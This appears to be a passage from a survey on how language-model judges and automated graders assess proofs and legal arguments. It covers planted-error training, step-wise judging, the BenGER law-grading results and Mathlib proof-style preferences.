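A correct verdict doesn't show that the grader found the real flaw. *LeanSide* (2026) translates the steps of a student's written proof into Lean and checks them one by one. It rejected only 4% of the correct steps it translated faithfully, but experts found that just 63% of its error messages for single steps described what was actually wrong.

Training a grader only to predict the mark does little to teach it to find real errors, because an invented objection can justify a low mark as well as a real one. If the error's location is known, training can reward the grader for finding it. For example, researchers could plant an error in one step of a correct proof and reward the grader only for identifying that step. They would also need to include unaltered correct proofs and reward the grader for finding no errors in them, or it would learn to object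 to everything.

A judgment's format can make its objections easier to check. *StepWiser* (2025) shows its judge one section of a solution at a time, along with the problem and the preceding steps, and requires the judge to explain any error before giving a verdict. A person or another model can then check one specific claim instead of the whole solution.

*SnapJudge* (2026) uses a more demanding procedure for proofs in machine-learning papers, where a determined reader can always find some defect. The judge rederives the result and lists every defect it can find, however trivial. It then tries to repair the worst defect and scores only that one. A counterexample to one step isn't enough to reject the proof, because another argument might replace that step. With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a flawed proof a worse score than a sound one with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.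 The test had only 17 flawed and 13 sound proofs, and the labels came from reviewers' comments.

### Questions without a cheap check

In some fields, no answer key, test or proof checker can settle whether an argument is right. In *BenGER* (2026), language models and people graded solutions to problems in German law. Human reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points, a gap of several grades. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 graded well enough to replace a randomly chosen reviewer.

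When the standard was one expert's marks, however, GPT-5.4-mini met it for solutions written by people but not for those written by language models, which are what pairwise judges usually read. On whether the legal result was correct, the correlation between human and automatic marks was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for model-written ones. Agreement was highest on criteria with a clear structure and lowest on presentation, so a judge that decides by presentation is relying on the criterion where it agrees least with people.

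A pairwise judge can still be useful once something else has settled correctness. Reviewers of Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, often request changes to proofs that already work. *ProofJudge* (2026) had six models score the versions before and after such changes, without telling them that another version existed. Depending on the model, the accepted version received the higher score in 63.5% to 80.8% of 218 cases. Scores varied between runs, so small differences between the models mean little. Preferring the neater version is legitimate here, as long as both versions prove the same statement.

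When the judge cannot determine which response is correct, it can look for the point on which they disagree. For example, two long legal opinions may differ only on whether a letter counted as notice of termination. If the judge cannot tell which is right, it can return a tie and name the disputed point, so that a lawyer only has to resolve that question and does not have to compare the full opinions.
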